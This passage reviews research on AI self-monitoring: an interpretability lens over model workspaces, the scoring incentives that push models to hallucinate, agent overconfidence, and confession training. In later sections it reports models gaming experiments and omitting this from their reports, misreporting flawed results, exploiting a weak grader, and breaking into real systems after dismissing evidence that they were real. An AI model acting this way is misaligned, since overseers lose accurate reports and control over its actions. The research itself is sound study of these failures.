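token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, J is the average effect of changing them, and W is the model's table for turning final activations into token scores. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging is essential because an activation might affect a word in a single passage for reasons specific to that passage. An effect that persists across many passages suggests that the activation stands for the word.

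If the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the model was using this information, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar problems, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

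Swaps also changed what the model reported about itself. The researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name the sport. The lens showed "soccer" just before the reply. When the researchers swapped in "rugby", the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that the lens can read the *J-space*. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a model's activations, but the model's reports depend heavily on it. The researchers split the patterns for various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely replies on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

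Information outside the J-space can still guide behaviour. When a passage has lines of a fixed width, the model counts characters so it can break the next line in the right place. The lens shows this count only when someone asks for it. In another test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model replied "French", but it continued the passage in Spanish.

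This helps explain how a probe can find a sign of error that the model doesn't report. The sign may be in activity that guides the next word but that the model can't use to answer questions. It also suggests how the model detects injected concepts. When the researchers disabled the 1% of the model's components that were best at passing J-space content from one part of the text to another, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce the rate.

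Suppressing the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect on descriptions of how a person feels while waiting for bad news. Claude therefore also draws on the J-space for descriptions that aren't about itself, so the experiment doesn't establish that its accounts of its experience describe its own states.

### Signs of failure that the model does not mention

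Most of the J-space contents in these experiments were first-order, such as "spider" or "Spanish". Gurnee and colleagues also looked for second-order contents, which would indicate that a model was monitoring its own behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers identified which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then prefilled its reply with the other. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space right after the prefill, much more so than in the base model. Yet the model argued for the outcome it had not preferred in 88% of cases. When the prefill was a factual mistake or attributed an obviously wrong preference to a third person, the model argued for the mistake only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected it or stopped. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model showed signs of monitoring in both situations but used control mainly when the mistake was factual.

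In another experiment, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden subject nearly always appeared in the J-space. So did words that suggest a reaction to failing.

| Trials on which the word appeared | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
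| "Damn" | 30% | 82% |

Neither kind of word ever appeared when the model was told to think about the subject. The copied text didn't show whether the model had succeeded, so a reaction to failure would have to come from its internal state. This would be an error signal like the one that accompanies a slip of the finger.

Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation. The words could be a response to the instruction, because being told not to think about something may bring failure to mind whether or not one fails. An error signal should appear after failures but not after successes, and the experiment had very few successes to compare with the failures. An instruction that the model could follow about half the time would provide a better test. Such a test could start from the instruction to "ignore" a subject, since the model suppressed the subject better with that wording.

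### What Dehaene and Naccache would test next

The J-space was inspired by the theory that the brain has a global workspace, a limited store of information that many brain processes can use. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, assessed the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), using the 2017 distinction between global availability and self-monitoring. They consider the evidence for global availability clear, because swapping one item in the J-space changes the answers to many different questions. They see only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring.

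The researchers were struck that base models already have a workspace but show little sign of monitoring themselves. Self-monitoring seems to come with post-training. Base models are therefore a real example of global availability without self-monitoring, which the 2017 account allowed for.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that human introspection has limits. In experiments on choice blindness, people explain a choice without noticing that it is not the one they made. Similarly, when researchers asked a language model how it had added two numbers, its explanation had little to do with the method it had used. A model may therefore be able to report an intermediate result, such as "spider", without being able to describe the process that produced it.

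The two neuroscientists list several differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. Activity in the brain can sustain itself, while a model computes only when it has text to process or produce. A model also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting change in its connections. This last difference matters for self-monitoring because a system that keeps nothing between conversations can't build a record of its own mistakes unless someone stores the record elsewhere.

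Their suggestions have already led to new experiments, including one that adapts a test of whether people can override an automatic response. Claude received a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as France in a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. The model seems to need the concept in its workspace to hold back the obvious answer, which is a form of control.

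Dehaene and Naccache still want to know whether the J-space contains a model's confidence, its detection of errors and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. They consider the appearance of "damn" similar to error detection, but it came from a task that no user would set, so ordinary questions would be a more useful test. Researchers could look for words such as "unsure" in the J-space before a model answers and check whether these words predict the model's own errors better than another model's. They could then swap "unsure" for "certain" and see whether the model still declines to answer.

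## From 2025: tests and rewards that make admitting ignorance worthwhile

A model that estimates its own uncertainty well may still answer when it should decline, because developers have usually trained and tested models in ways that give no credit for "I don't know". In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that this scoring helps explain why language models still *hallucinate*, or produce plausible but false statements.

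### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Guessing is sensible on most tests because a wrong answer earns the same as a blank. Even a date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

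To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another language model rate each reply from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may get a lower rating than a fair reply containing false statements. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the problem, because this scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

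Students face the same incentive in exams, but they also learn outside school that bluffing can embarrass them. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always in "test-taking" mode. Their argument is close to the claim about well-specified problems, but they blame the scoring.

The argument proves that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not how much the tests cause real models to guess, since developers can train for other goals too. Measuring that requires experiments that change the rewards, or comparisons between models from different developers.

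### Errors that begin in pretraining

Scoring can explain why hallucinations persist after post-training, but base models hallucinate too, before anyone has rewarded them for passing a test. Kalai and colleagues explain this separately, and their explanation applies even if every statement in the training text is true.

To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. The researchers prove that a base model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements as true or false. The exact result subtracts a term for poor calibration and another that is small when there are many more possible false statements than true ones. For some facts, this classification is impossible. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday.

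For such facts, the researchers can estimate the error rate from the training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of single mentions, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next birthday belongs to someone whose birthday has not yet appeared. A base model asked about birthdays from the same source should therefore get at least about 20% of them wrong, because it can only guess birthdays that were not in its training text.

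This is consistent with the good calibration of base models. A calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday spreads its probability over all 365 dates, so if it writes a date, the date is almost certainly wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid all such errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a model in that direction by teaching it to abstain, if abstaining were rewarded.

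### A stated penalty for errors

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. This condition is Chow's rule with t in place of 1 − d.

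If t is 0.75, an error loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Answering with 80% confidence then earns 0.2 points on average, and answering with 70% confidence loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at a threshold of 90%. At a threshold of zero, there is no penalty, as in an ordinary test.

Some human exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams. Researchers had also tried them in specialized hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. They doubt that a few extra honesty tests can outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

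They also want each question to state its confidence threshold. When the penalty for a wrong answer is unstated, a high penalty favours cautious models and a low one favours bold models. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best in every case by adjusting when it answers. For example, a model that is 80% sure should answer if the threshold is 75% but decline if it is 90%. Testers can check for this by repeating questions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

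### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Rewards for right answers taught DeepSeek's R1-Zero to check its work, but they gave it no reason to admit that it could not solve a problem. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta examined how reasoning training affects whether models decline to answer. Their test, AbstentionBench, combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. For example, a problem with missing details might ask how long a tank takes to fill but omit the flow rate.

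AbstentionBench tested 20 models and found that reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. The decline extended to maths and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning most heavily. A carefully written prompt made models abstain more often, but the researchers did not think it fixed the underlying problem.

The result fits the argument about incentives. If every training problem has an answer, and only a right answer earns a reward, a model never benefits from concluding that a question is unanswerable. It may do better by making up a plausible flow rate and continuing. But reasoning training also changes many other things about a model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

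### Paying for honest confidence

Mehul Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They had a model give an answer and state its confidence in it, q, as a number between 0 and 1. Their reward subtracts a Brier-score penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores −0.81.

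If the answer has a probability p of being right, averaging over the two outcomes gives

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The second term is zero when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, and any other confidence lowers the reward. The best policy is therefore to give the most likely answer and report an accurate confidence in it.

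Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. The table shows the expected reward for four replies.

| Reply | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A, with 70% confidence | 0.49 |
| A, with 100% confidence | 0.40 |
| B, with 30% confidence | 0.09 |
| B, with 100% confidence | −0.40 |

An ordinary reward for right answers would give the first two replies 0.7 each on average, so it would not favor the honest one.

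The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Even if the penalty were only doubled, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary rewards made calibration worse, while their own reward improved it substantially without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question not used in training. This is more direct evidence for the role of incentives than AbstentionBench provides, because the two training methods both use problems with fixed answers and differ mainly in what they reward. As in text prediction, the problem was well specified and the score depended on accurate confidence, so training encouraged it.

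The method takes more computing because the model writes an extra passage about its uncertainty, and training requires questions with known answers. It also provides only an estimate, so someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on. That can be an advantage, since a hospital and a quiz team could use the same model with different thresholds.

### How often leading models guess

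Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, applied a fixed penalty for wrong answers in a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have to answer from memory, without tools. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error loses 1 point. This is the same penalty as in the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%, although the instructions don't give that number.

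The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to get right, including those where it abstained or was only partly right. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong. A model with a rate of 50% gave wrong answers to half the questions it failed to get right, which doesn't mean that half of all its answers are false.

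Jackson and colleagues report that in November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth.

A year later, hallucination rates differed widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, where effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and, at high effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

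The table also includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy and score. The share of wrong answers and the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Score if an error loses 1 | Loses 3 | Loses 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
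| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

With no penalty, Fable 5.2 leads and Argon comes last. With a penalty of 3 (a threshold of 75%), Fable 5.2 and both Gemini models are about level. With a penalty of 9, Argon leads. However, the models were not told about these larger penalties and might have abstained more often if they had been.

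The hallucination rate can mislead when models differ in accuracy. Fable 5.2's rate works out at about 57%, higher than Opus 5.5's 50%, yet it gave fewer wrong answers. Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, so its wrong answers were a larger share of the smaller number of questions it did not answer correctly.

A high rate also doesn't prove that a model ignored its doubts. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 10% chance on each of another 20. If an error loses 1 point, it should answer the first 80 and decline the rest. It will get about 64 right and 16 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 16/36, or 44%, even though it has made the best possible use of what it knows. To lower the rate without losing right answers, it would need to identify which of the 80 answers were wrong.

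### Whether scoring explains the differences

Test scoring may make guessing attractive, but developers can still build a strong model that rarely guesses, as Gemini 4 Argon shows. Developers compete on much the same public tests, so if those tests forced models to guess, leading models should guess about equally often.

The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, gives a hallucination rate of 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon, a later Google model, had a rate of 15% on the original version of the test, and its accuracy was 50%, 5 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For every 100 questions, Argon therefore gave about 5 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones. This would lower its place in a ranking by accuracy, but it raised its score with penalties by about 10 points. The two models also differ in other ways, so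 a change in willingness to guess may not explain all of the difference in their results.

OpenAI, where three of the four researchers behind the guessing argument worked, has a mixed record. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was much lower, at 50% on the revised test, but GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests.

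That index does give models some credit for not guessing. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the latest version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counted for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Most of the other tests measure how well models carry out tasks or solve problems. A developer can therefore rise in the ranking while its models guess more, as Kalai and colleagues would expect when only a small part of the score discourages guessing.

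Reasoning effort may also affect the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high effort. With longer reasoning, the model may find a plausible answer to questions it would otherwise have declined. This resembles the AbstentionBench result, but it is a single comparison, and some of the additional answers may have been right.

### Objections to rewarding abstention

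People may not want a model that often declines to answer. On AA-Omniscience, Argon gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about half of the questions, and a user who repeatedly gets no answer may switch to a competitor's model that answers more often. Steyvers and Peters noted that the people who rate replies during post-training also tend to prefer confident ones. A company could therefore lose customers by making its model more honest, even if every benchmark penalised errors.

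Some evidence points the other way. Liu and colleagues cite research in which users thought a model more accurate when it was more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones and expressed that confidence faithfully. They also describe medical uses in which "I don't know" is valuable because the case then goes to a doctor, for example when the evidence conflicts or the patient's record is incomplete.

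If a model can search for the answer, abstaining may add only a short delay, but a person with no other source of help loses more when a model declines. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with limited knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with access to tools. One example was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

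The threshold is harder to choose because, as with Chow's character reader, it should depend on what people will do with the answers. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally match the harm errors cause, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. They accept that stated thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary. Testing models at several thresholds at least shows whether they can adapt, whereas a single penalty, like the one in AA-Omniscience, favours models that suit it.

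Simple penalties also treat all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date gets the same penalty as one that describes the wrong person, though the second is useless. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, and that a model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail or asking a question.

Finally, a penalty can only make a model act on doubts it has. The model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital may have none. If it is 99% sure, it should answer even when an error loses 9 points. A test with penalties will lower its score, but the model will keep making the mistake until training corrects the false belief or lowers the model's confidence in it.

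## From 2025: agents that must watch their own actions

When a chatbot gets a question wrong, it usually makes one mistake, which the user may spot. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through many steps, such as editing files or running programs, and its earlier actions affect its later steps. If it misreads a file at step 5, it may spend the next 50 steps building on that error.

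### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. If it repairs none of its errors, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs half of them, only 0.5% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
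|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 61% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% |

Bad repairs can cancel this gain. If the agent repairs half of its errors but also spoils one correct step in 200, its reliability per step is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 99%, the same as without any repairs.

In real tasks, many errors do no harm, but a single wrong assumption can cause a series of them. Some actions can't be undone. An agent can rewrite a faulty paragraph, but it can't recall an email or restore a record that has no backup, so it needs to detect the problem before it acts. Nobody marks each step as right or wrong, and the user normally sees only the result, which may look fine despite earlier errors.

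### Forecasts before, during and after a task

An agent that could forecast its own failures would know when to hand a task to someone else. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make such forecasts, using 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Each task required changes to a real program, on average 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model did the work, and other copies estimated its chance of success at different stages. The table shows the average estimates.

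| Model | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the task | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Estimates made before the work began were also too high. Gemini's averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

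Confidence estimates fell during the task about as much when the attempt succeeded as when it failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. A company that used these estimates to stop attempts that would fail would therefore have stopped many that would have succeeded too.

Confidence then rose again once the models saw finished code. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a program. Before starting, the model gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser software. After reading the finished code, which looked sensible, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws attention away from what makes the task difficult. In all three models, estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with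 AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 against 0.51 to 0.58. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 programming tasks and estimate their chance of success after every use of a tool. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. This difference helped to distinguish successes from failures early in a task, but confidence on the failed tasks eventually caught up. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

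The two experiments had conflicting results on whether confidence rises or falls during a task. Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and newer models, and took their estimates from a separate copy of the model that read the record of the work. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. In both experiments, agents were overconfident, and watching more of the work did not reliably improve the confidence estimates.

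### Acting on a forecast

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models would decline work they were likely to fail. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. A model could fulfil half of the contracts on average, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. As in *Jeopardy!*, a model should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

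Only some models learned from this feedback. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it used its existing ability to tell which contracts it could fulfil. That ability had not improved. Suppose a model can fulfil five of ten contracts. If it accepts all ten, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the five it is most confident about, and can fulfil three of those, it earns $1.

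All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates, although many were cautious about risk. Their control was therefore adequate, and they lost money because their monitoring was too optimistic. Financial penalties for failure did not correct this optimism by themselves. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

### Looking for bugs

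Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by telling a model to find problems in finished code and then estimate its chance of success, rather than just asking whether the code was correct. In one task, the code was a one-line addition that looked reasonable but failed. A model asked only whether the code was correct gave it an 85% chance of success, while one told to look for bugs gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would drop the new information before anyone saw it.

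Across the three models, the share of failed tasks that reviewers rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. But when most attempts fail, lower estimates will look better calibrated anyway. For GPT-5.2 Codex, confidence fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked about as well. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that they found some real faults, although the differences could be due to chance. The more thorough review also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

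Asking several companies' models for a forecast was not a good substitute. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. A second model adds little if it overestimates success as the first does, just as a monitor adds little if it makes the same errors as the actor. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of their shared predictions were right.

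### Work without an answer key

Hidden tests decided whether the code in these experiments worked, but much office work has no such test. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives models some of its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judges the results as it would an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the best models met 65% of the criteria. These models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

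One of the failures was in self-monitoring. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had noticed the anomaly but looked for the cause in the models instead of its own setup. In terms of Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop, the agent noted the problem but assessed it wrongly.

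A month later, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its benchmark index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard.

A model that favours its own work is less likely to improve it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. But not all models prefer their own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than code from other companies' models, while Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. GPT's code worked more often, so its higher ratings may have been partly justified. The models were overconfident about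 one another's code as well as their own, so self-preference can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

An agent may also detect a problem and leave it out of its report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way to train AI models. When their methods did not work, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If such a method has an even chance of beating the standard one in any single run, the best of ten runs will beat it 99.9% of the time. The models' working notes show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

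### Mistaking a real system for a simulated one

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

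Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins to an honest mistake, since the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. The bias was clearest in Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by clear recognition that the evidence was real. After 72% of its actions, the model explained the evidence away as part of the simulation, and after the rest it did not address the question.

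This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. Anthropic therefore also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its replies. Later in the run, that share fell to almost zero, even though there was more evidence by then that the systems were real.

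The incident loosely resembles a failure of reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined. In both cases, the system misjudges where information comes from and then acts on it. But here the model interpreted its observations according to an expectation from its instructions, rather than mistaking its own output for an observation.

Better monitoring might not have been enough. In one set of reruns, Anthropic added signs that the systems were real. The model then wrote that they might be real in about 88% of replies, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. When one line stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped using that route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

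The model's recent activity also weakened its control. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if the model had taken three more turns in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". An agent that works for hours may therefore need checks throughout the task, since an instruction given at the start can become less effective.

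Other models behaved differently. An internal research model eventually realised it was on the real internet and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that calls everything a simulation would also be correct in these tests, so they can't establish how well the newer models would distinguish real surroundings from simulated ones.

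### Rewarding confessions separately

An agent that knows it has cut corners has a reason to hide it if admitting it would lower its reward. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes a way to remove that reason. After the model answers, a further message asks it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

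Suppose a model earns one point for an answer by cheating undetected. If a single grader marked both the answer and the admission, admitting the cheating would lose that point. With separate rewards, the model keeps the point and earns another for admitting it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where offenders can collect the reward for turning themselves in and also keep the proceeds.

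OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the word counts wrong, then wrote in its confession that it had not followed the instruction.

On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of those violations unconfessed.

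A further experiment used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the grader's errors, so its answers scored higher while becoming less accurate. Its confessions became more honest over the same period, because admitting the exploit was an easy way to earn the reward for confessions.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, tested on a small scale. A confession comes after the action, so it can alert a supervisor but can't undo a deleted file. Most of the missing confessions involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. Confession training therefore teaches a model to report the errors it detects, but not to detect more of them. For example, a model that has mistaken a real system for a simulation may find nothing to confess.

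The method also relies on the truth being easier to produce than a convincing lie. OpenAI's grader judges the model's account and the evidence for it, so it can work without first establishing whether the model really followed its instructions. This may work less well as models get better at predicting which accounts a grader will accept. When a confession reports no lapses, verifying it can be as hard as checking the original work.

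### Problems that no formula can solve

Johnson and colleagues argue that self-monitoring matters most for intractable problems, which methods such as calculation and optimisation can't solve. A problem may be intractable because its goals conflict and there is no common scale for weighing them. It can also be intractable because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the situation keeps changing or is unlike anything seen before. In other cases, a best answer may exist but take too much computing to find.

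People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal procedures where those apply. These strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible advice, but they recommend opposite actions. Johnson and colleagues therefore think that a person or machine needs three further processes to manage its strategies:

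- *Seeking inputs* means finding the information that a strategy needs. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history.
- *Resolving conflicts* means choosing between strategies that disagree. The cardiologist has to decide whether to trust her own judgement or her colleague's.
- *Monitoring outcomes* means checking whether the result is plausible. GPT-6 Astra skipped this check when it accepted that 22% of its runs had returned nothing because of the models it was testing.

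A well-specified problem removes much of the need for an agent to monitor itself. A maths problem contains the necessary information, all sound methods lead to the same answer, and the answer key shows whether the result is correct.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that ordinary training will teach these processes. Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a penalty calculated from its outputs. Two models can give the same good advice, one because it weighed the situation and the other because the advice resembles what graders have liked before. Both receive the same loss, so training doesn't favor the first model. The difference shows only when a new situation requires different advice.

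DeepSeek's R1-Zero is partial evidence against this view, because it learned to check its work even though it was rewarded only for final answers. Johnson and colleagues accept that a loss on outputs may indirectly favour good strategies. But they distinguish checking one's reasoning on a well-structured task from weighing several perspectives on a messy one, which is where they think current AI is weakest. R1-Zero's reward was reliable because each problem had a known answer, whereas the reward for an intractable problem has to come from someone's opinion of the output.

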